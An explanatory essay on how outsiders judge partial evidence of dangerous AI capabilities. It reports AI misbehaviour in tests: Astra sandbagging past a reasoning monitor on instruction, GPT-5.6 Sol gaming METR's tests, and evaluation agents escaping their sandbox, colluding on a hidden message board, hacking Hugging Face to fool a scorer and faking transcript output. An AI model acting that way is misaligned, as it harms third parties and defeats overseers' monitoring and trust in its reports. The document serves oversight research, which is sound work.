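# Partial evidence of dangerous AI capabilities and how outside parties respond to it

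## What counts as partial evidence of a dangerous capability, and why is it partial?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, these developers usually run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. It also compares them with its safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and commits the company to add safeguards, or to stop, when a model reaches a threshold.

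Outsiders such as regulators, rival firms and independent researchers usually cannot rerun a developer's tests on the same version of the model, read the full logs, or find out which results the developer left unpublished. This makes their evidence partial. It raises the probability that a danger is real, but they cannot fully inspect it, repeat it or settle what it means.

### Capability, propensity and harm

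A model has a capability if it can do a task at all. Its propensity is how likely it is to use that capability harmfully. Harm is damage to actual people and systems. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others, as was the case with OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, which harmed a real third party. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, took no part, though OpenAI said it is more capable than Sol (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the harm from Astra as "plausible but not yet realized".

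Propensity is harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the company built after the Hugging Face break-in. The model works on nearly impossible hacking problems, while a decoy service outside the assigned target holds an easier way to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it. But when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a different simulation in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute stated more plainly that the internet was off limits, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra, the more capable model, had done no known damage, and its propensity to do damage depended heavily on who tested it and how they worded the task.

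### How the evidence reaches outsiders

Evidence of a dangerous capability comes out in roughly six forms.

- The developer's own tests, in a system card. Outsiders get scores and a description of the method, seldom the questions or the full transcripts.
- A threshold declaration, such as OpenAI's announcement that a model is "High" or "Critical" in some field. One word stands for many tests plus a judgement by the company's leadership.
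- An incident report. It can establish capability and harm together, at least in the setting where the incident happened, but the company explaining the incident may be the one that caused it. Fortune noted that a second, unreleased model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI has deactivated this model without publicly naming it.
- A leak. The documents may be genuine and still lack the tests behind them, and whoever passed them on picked the pages.
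- Staff testimony. Employees know more than they are free to show. Forkast, a news site, named two researchers who had voiced deep concern that Astra's reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, and called this internal dissent. OpenAI had reported the same decline in the system card, so the testimony gave outsiders a sense of how seriously some specialists took it, and no new data.
- A decision not to release a model, or to release it only to a few customers. Outsiders see the act and have to guess at the reason, because danger, high running costs and unfinished work can all produce the same delay.

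### Where the gaps come from

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test by writing good prompts, supplying tools, and letting it run for long enough. A model that fails under weak elicitation may still have the ability, so a score usually shows the minimum a model can do. In the system card, OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that further training, better prompts, and longer runs, among other things, might raise the result. Run time alone can determine whether a model passes. Astra needed 29 hours to build its first working attack on a hardened web browser, so an evaluator who stopped the test after a day would have recorded a failure.

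Refusals also lower scores. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological know-how. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90%. The company's warning threshold for that test was 80%, so whether Astra exceeded it depended on how OpenAI scored refusals.

Scores can also overstate a capability, which readers may miss if they have learned to treat scores as lower bounds. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different flaw that was already public and exploited that instead. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that some of the test material had been in the model's training data.

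A model's reasoning may also identify the situation as a test. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search that text for remarks about being evaluated. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator (a body outside the developer that tests its models), had three days with a near-final version of Astra and found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way. Results can be biased in either direction, since a model might behave well because its reasoning treats the situation as a test, or recklessly because its reasoning treats the target as simulated. UK AISI could not tell whether Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly identified them as simulated.

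A worse possibility is that a model underperforms deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instruction also told Astra to evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered incorrectly. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because OpenAI had asked for the deception, these runs are evidence of the models' ability to sandbag but hardly any evidence of their tendency to do so. OpenAI still concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag.

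Once a model gets nearly every task in a test right, the test is saturated, and the score no longer shows the limit of the model's ability. OpenAI has retired both evaluations it used to judge High capability in hacking because models had saturated them, and it is considering retiring two of its four biology tests at the High level. Nobody yet knows what score on a replacement test should count as alarming. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for three new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

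Developers withhold some evidence because publishing it would be dangerous. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, and details of how the attacks worked, to protect machines that still run the vulnerable versions. That is a good reason, but without those details, the most alarming result in the system card is among the hardest for outsiders to check.

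Companies also withhold evidence to protect commercial secrets, especially about models they use in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosing how much computing power such a model receives, or which model family it belongs to, can reveal research plans to competitors. They suggest that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted third parties. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a model is used, but neither currently specifies what developers must make public about that use.

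The developer then chooses what to publish. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published the Astra system card and a short summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The summary reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor (closer to what its makers intend) but does not mention how often the model's reasoning referred to being tested. The system card does, and OpenAI expanded its caveats on the point six days later. Someone who read only the summary would have got a more favourable picture of the model, though the omission need not be dishonest. Outside testers narrow such gaps, but the developer largely sets the terms of their access.

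### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Even a full set of test results would not settle whether the tests measure the danger. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, calls this validity and notes that benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world. In biology, for example, leading models outscore experts on written tests of laboratory problem-solving, but growing a virus also takes manual skill and practice, which written tests don't measure.

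*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the gap. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody received protocols or coaching. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

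Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result gives sceptics considerable support. The AI group did no better than the other group, even though the models were among the best available at the time and participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers had also made the work easier than it would be in practice by supplying the materials and splitting the process into separate tasks.

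The same numbers can also support a more worried reading, because with nine successes in total, the main comparison could have detected only a very large effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they got, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have meant nine or ten finishers in the AI group instead of about five, and chance can easily hide a difference of that size. The AI group did better on the cell-growing task, 68.8% against 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Across the tasks, it was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74,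 which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

An outsider can fairly infer from the trial that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, and that an effect much above 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely. It is unclear whether the true effect was zero or a doubling. The trial is even weaker evidence about 2026 models, trained biologists, or novices who are good at using AI (40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine). Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

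### One model, three measurements

The laboratory result is ambiguous because so few people succeeded. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, got a result that was ambiguous because of how it could be scored. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

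GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with this set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol made interim submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count the runs in which Sol cheated.

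| How METR scored cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

There is a case for each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure is reasonable because the model didn't do the assigned task, but this understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did, although breaking into a test environment is also a skill, and arguably a more worrying one. Leaving the runs out avoids both judgments, but it left METR with no data at all on several long tasks, and long tasks carry most of the information about a strong model. As a result, the upper limit of the estimate was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time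 work.

METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. An outsider can conclude that the test did not establish how capable the model is, and that an organisation with more access than the public was not alarmed. Anyone who quotes 11 hours as a sign of slow progress, or 270 hours as a sign of an explosion, has chosen a scoring rule without telling the reader.

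The cheating was also evidence of propensity, and METR took it as partly good news. The model misbehaved openly and OpenAI caught and reported it, which suggested to METR that the company would catch worse misbehaviour too. METR added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Astra came out just over two months later with a much cleaner record in OpenAI's tests and reasoning that was harder to monitor. By METR's argument, Astra could be safer or could be hiding more of its misbehaviour.

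### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers sometimes announce that they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. This reflects the limits of their tests, not how likely it is that the model has reached the threshold. A developer that thinks the chance is 10% can say it as truthfully as one that thinks it is 80%. In the novice trial, for example, the success rate with AI on the main measure was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the threshold were doubling a novice's chance of success, the trial could not rule that out, because 2 lies inside the interval. It also could not rule out that AI halved the chance, because 0.5 lies inside the interval too.

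The phrase can also become true either because the model gets stronger or because the tests are no longer hard enough to show that it lacks the capability. Outsiders who hear only the announcement do not know which has happened.

OpenAI first faced this problem in biology, where a model reaches its High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, and treated it as High as a precaution, without claiming proof that it could give such help. Fourteen months later, OpenAI still classified Astra as "precautionarily" High. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning lines on three of the four relevant tests, but OpenAI acknowledged that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

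The trial by Hong and colleagues took place in the same summer as OpenAI's 2025 rating. The two are compatible, so people who cite one against the other are probably mistaken. OpenAI could not rule out meaningful help, and neither could the trial, which had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. An outsider can infer from the rating that the written tests gave OpenAI no reassurance, but not that anyone has made a pathogen with a model's help, or could.

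In cybersecurity, the uncertain phase was short. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and building working attacks on them, without human intervention. The second is devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI published no scores. Axios reported the news first, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and said that development would slow until safeguards were ready. OpenAI also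 paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Outsiders could infer that the company took the results seriously enough to disrupt its own work, but they could not tell how likely it thought Critical was or which of the two abilities it had in mind. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

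By 1 September OpenAI had decided to rate Astra Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the decision and described the new evidence. Because ExploitBench was contaminated, the company had built a new test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts had also given Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, with source code and standard tools but no hints. The 29-hour browser attack turned out to have succeeded against a build without some of the normal protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt it to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

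A working attack is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because it shows that the thing can be done, but it is still partial. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and no solution to any of the seven hardest problems. These failures do not refute OpenAI's successes, since a test shows only the least a model can do, and the two teams may have used different set-ups and different ideas of "hardened". They are relevant, though, to whether Astra can break into "many" well-protected systems, as OpenAI's public explanation of the rating puts it. OpenAI's account of the expert-led attacks covers only one browser and one operating system, both unnamed. If OpenAI reported honestly, Astra can break into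 at least some well-protected software unaided, but outside readers have only the company's word that it can break into many. The rating also does not describe what an ordinary customer can get Astra to do, because the released version has safeguards against this use.

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating in 25 days for hacking, but has not reached one for biology in more than a year, largely because hacking is easier to test. A computer can check within hours whether an attack on a browser works, whereas testing whether a model helps novices in biology requires a laboratory, many novices and weeks of work. The hacking evidence may also become less partial over time. OpenAI has sent the flaws to the makers of the affected software, who can test them for themselves, and there will be less reason to keep the details secret once the makers have released fixes.

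## How can outsiders check what a developer says?

How much an outsider can confirm depends on how deeply they can probe a model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options for each.

### Testing the model

Anyone can test a released product. Such tests show what an ordinary customer can get the model to do and whether its refusals hold up. They reveal much less about what the model could do without safeguards, and query limits can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. Testing after release also comes too late to affect the decision to release.

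Some evaluators get black-box access earlier, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers but not look inside it. The developer can make their tests more informative by switching off the filters, showing the model's raw written reasoning, or supplying a version without the training that teaches it to refuse. Black-box testing can confirm that a dangerous ability exists but can't rule one out, because evaluators try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

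Grey-box access also gives evaluators a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is. Grey-box evaluators may also train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities it doesn't otherwise show.

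With white-box access, evaluators can see and alter all of the model's internal activity. They can find abilities that question-and-answer testing misses and look for internal signs of lying. This could help catch sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for significant jumps in capability, and white-box for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the results.

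The length of an outside evaluation matters as much as its depth. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had even less time with Astra. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. Developers can reasonably object that a long evaluation can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

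Evaluators also need information they can't get from the model, such as what was in its training data and what the developer's own tests found. Sometimes the developer gives them only an assurance. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is useful if OpenAI was honest and careful, but METR could not check it without seeing the results.

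### Auditing the company

Even an outsider who has examined one model completely has not examined the rest of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for testing one part of a company and drawing conclusions about the whole. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

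| Level | Time and access | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
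| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, samples of test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Whether the company ran its tests as described, followed its release rules and cherry-picked results | Problems in records that nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to all models, records of computing use, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
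| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet |

Auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 already feasible, thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment, and considered AAL-4 infeasible for now. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

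The Hugging Face break-in shows why the distinction between a model and a company matters. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, though OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator could have tested Sol for months, with every safeguard removed, without ever coming across the prototype.

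### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, a tool that uses language models to sort through security alerts. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had worked out that autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model powered them. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

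OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July, but nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI went public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

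The basic facts of the attack don't rest on OpenAI's word alone, because OpenAI and Hugging Face collected their records separately and the two sets match. This is about as good as evidence on an AI incident gets. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. According to an extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators took these actions from logs on a server that an agent had used and compared them with Hugging Face's own platform records.

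According to OpenAI's report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. They reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on its servers. They gained administrator-level control of one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

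The report also lists the signs OpenAI missed. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the package server, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw instances of both around that time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline and restricted what agents could do. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

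Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated these failures as the main news in the report, and OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A company has little to gain from inventing such admissions, so they are easier to believe than its reassurances. But OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and its report had less technical detail than Hugging Face's, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

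### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and they valued that use at about $400,000.

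The agreement covered seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done and how good the company's own investigation was. Nearly all the data came from 7–13 July, so the investigation did not cover the warning signs in May. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the broad terms of the arrangement. The investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

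The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site. In the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample could show how agents attacked, but not what share of them did. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They revised and expanded their report substantially as the data improved, so the public would have received a less detailed account if they had stopped after two days.

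They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity. OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the message board, so the check would not have exposed a developer that had altered both the board and the transcripts.

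### What they found, and what they could not establish

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased prototype powered roughly 95% of those, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

The 700 agents that took part were only a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never used the board. Of the 533 agents active there while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% soon joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside the task and unethical. This suggests that the overall share was small more because agents lacked the opportunity to join than because they showed restraint.

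The investigators also changed the public explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) first reported, in an account it called preliminary, that the models had broken in to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. But many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and the agents wrongly assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Outsiders could not have discovered this from Hugging Face's logs, which record actions. The investigators needed access to the agents' written reasoning.

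Some agents also falsified their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain commands whose displayed output is fake. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

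Another weakness was that the three investigators had far too much material to read themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and summarise what it found, and it produced well over a thousand pages. They caught errors in its work and noticed that its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Because Sol had itself taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it had misled them. The totals for agents and messages are probably the firmest results, because they come from a large body of records that the investigators could cross-check. The descriptions of motive deserve more caution because they depend more on examples that Sol selected.

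The investigators could not run new tests on the prototype, which OpenAI told them was unavailable even to its own researchers, so they could not find out whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their remit also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes would work. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

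### Incidents that took longer to come out

Hugging Face had good monitoring and chose to publish what it found. Other incidents became public only when the developer disclosed them. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the models ran without the safety monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions. The Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the misconfigured tests back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problems at least three months later.

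OpenAI's technical report contains a similar case that attracted less attention. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence that these events were connected to the July attack. It published the details on 26 August, three months later, after a much larger incident had prompted an investigation.

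Disclosure can be faster. Another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), and OpenAI had published its account by the 25th. By then the company had strengthened its monitoring and was under intense scrutiny, so this may not be typical.

Because of these delays, a lack of public reports is weak evidence that little has happened recently. On 15 July 2026, the public record contained no mention of Anthropic's breaches, OpenAI's incidents in May or the attack on Hugging Face that had ended two days earlier, though all of them had already taken place.

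We can't estimate from the delays how many incidents remain unknown, because they come only from cases that somebody eventually detected and disclosed. The known cases suggest that an attack is more likely to stay hidden if the victim has poor monitoring, or if the damage is confined to the developer's own systems and no outsider has a reason to investigate. OpenAI announced on 28 July that its review had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That gives some reason to think that very large incidents are rare at OpenAI, but the company had overlooked the largest one for a week.

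Gioino quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who told reporters after the summer's incidents that the evaluations developers publish before releasing a model may not represent how they have actually used it. If he is right, better testing of finished products will not reveal that use, and outsiders need to see what happens inside the company while a model is still in development.

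### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work within the company with access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

Such evaluators would not need to wait for an incident or an invitation. They could see models that the developer never releases, choose which logs to read, and compare the developer's public statements with its records. There is a modest precedent. Charnock and colleagues' paper on internal deployments describes how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

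The main worry is whether evaluators are independent. An evaluator who needs the developer's consent for access has a reason to avoid offending it, and even full access is of limited use to the public if the developer controls what the evaluator may publish. The terms METR and Redwood worked under drew this complaint even though the investigators had been open about them. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views can be right, because the terms were generous for the AI industry but much narrower than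 those of a crash investigation.

An auditor whose income depends on the company it audits has a motive to go easy on it, and a company that can choose its auditor may look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors should draw their income from several sources and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, they would bar auditors from taking payment from the companies they audit. METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment, but then someone else has to fund the work. The Hugging Face investigation also still depended on OpenAI for computing worth about as much as an AAL-1 audit.

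Developers worry about confidentiality. An evaluator with an employee's access could leak security weaknesses or, after moving to a rival, share knowledge of how a model was trained, perhaps unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with methods from other industries, such as supervised document rooms, accounts that expire, and strict limits on what each evaluator can see. But any limit on what evaluators can see could also cause them to miss a problem. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full findings to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter version to the public. The public would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent.

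Employee-level access may also be less powerful than it sounds. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the package server as a message board, and let the test continue. OpenAI conceded in its report that its incident response leaders did not grasp the board's significance even after the 5 July compromise. An embedded evaluator might have read the same alert and recognised the danger, particularly if looking for misbehaviour was their whole job. But to prevent the attack, they would also have needed a way to reach someone with the power to stop the test, and that person would have had to act on the warning.

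## How was the warning about Claude Mythos Preview received?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Most of its evidence was software flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Publishing them would have helped attackers, so outsiders at first had to take much of the announcement on trust. Over the following months they tested the model, tried to repeat its discoveries with cheaper models, and counted how many of the flaws had been fixed.

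### What Anthropic claimed, showed and withheld

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack built on one. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated system, telling the model in effect to find a security vulnerability, and letting it read and run the code. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, and another copy filtered out trivial reports.

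The examples Carlini and colleagues could describe in full were flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the machine. They thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, however, and reported that the model failed to turn a flaw in one virtual-machine program into a working attack.

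They saw a larger jump in building exploits than in finding flaws. When they gave Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirmed that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and link those into complete attacks.

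Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had patched them, and offered two other kinds of evidence instead. Hired security experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from that sample to thousands of serious flaws but said they could not be certain of the total, a caveat missing from the announcement. They also published hashes of several unreleased reports and exploits. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and anyone who later sees the file can check that it matches. A match would show that Anthropic had the file in April, but the researchers acknowledged that until the file is released, it could be empty. They accepted that the secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

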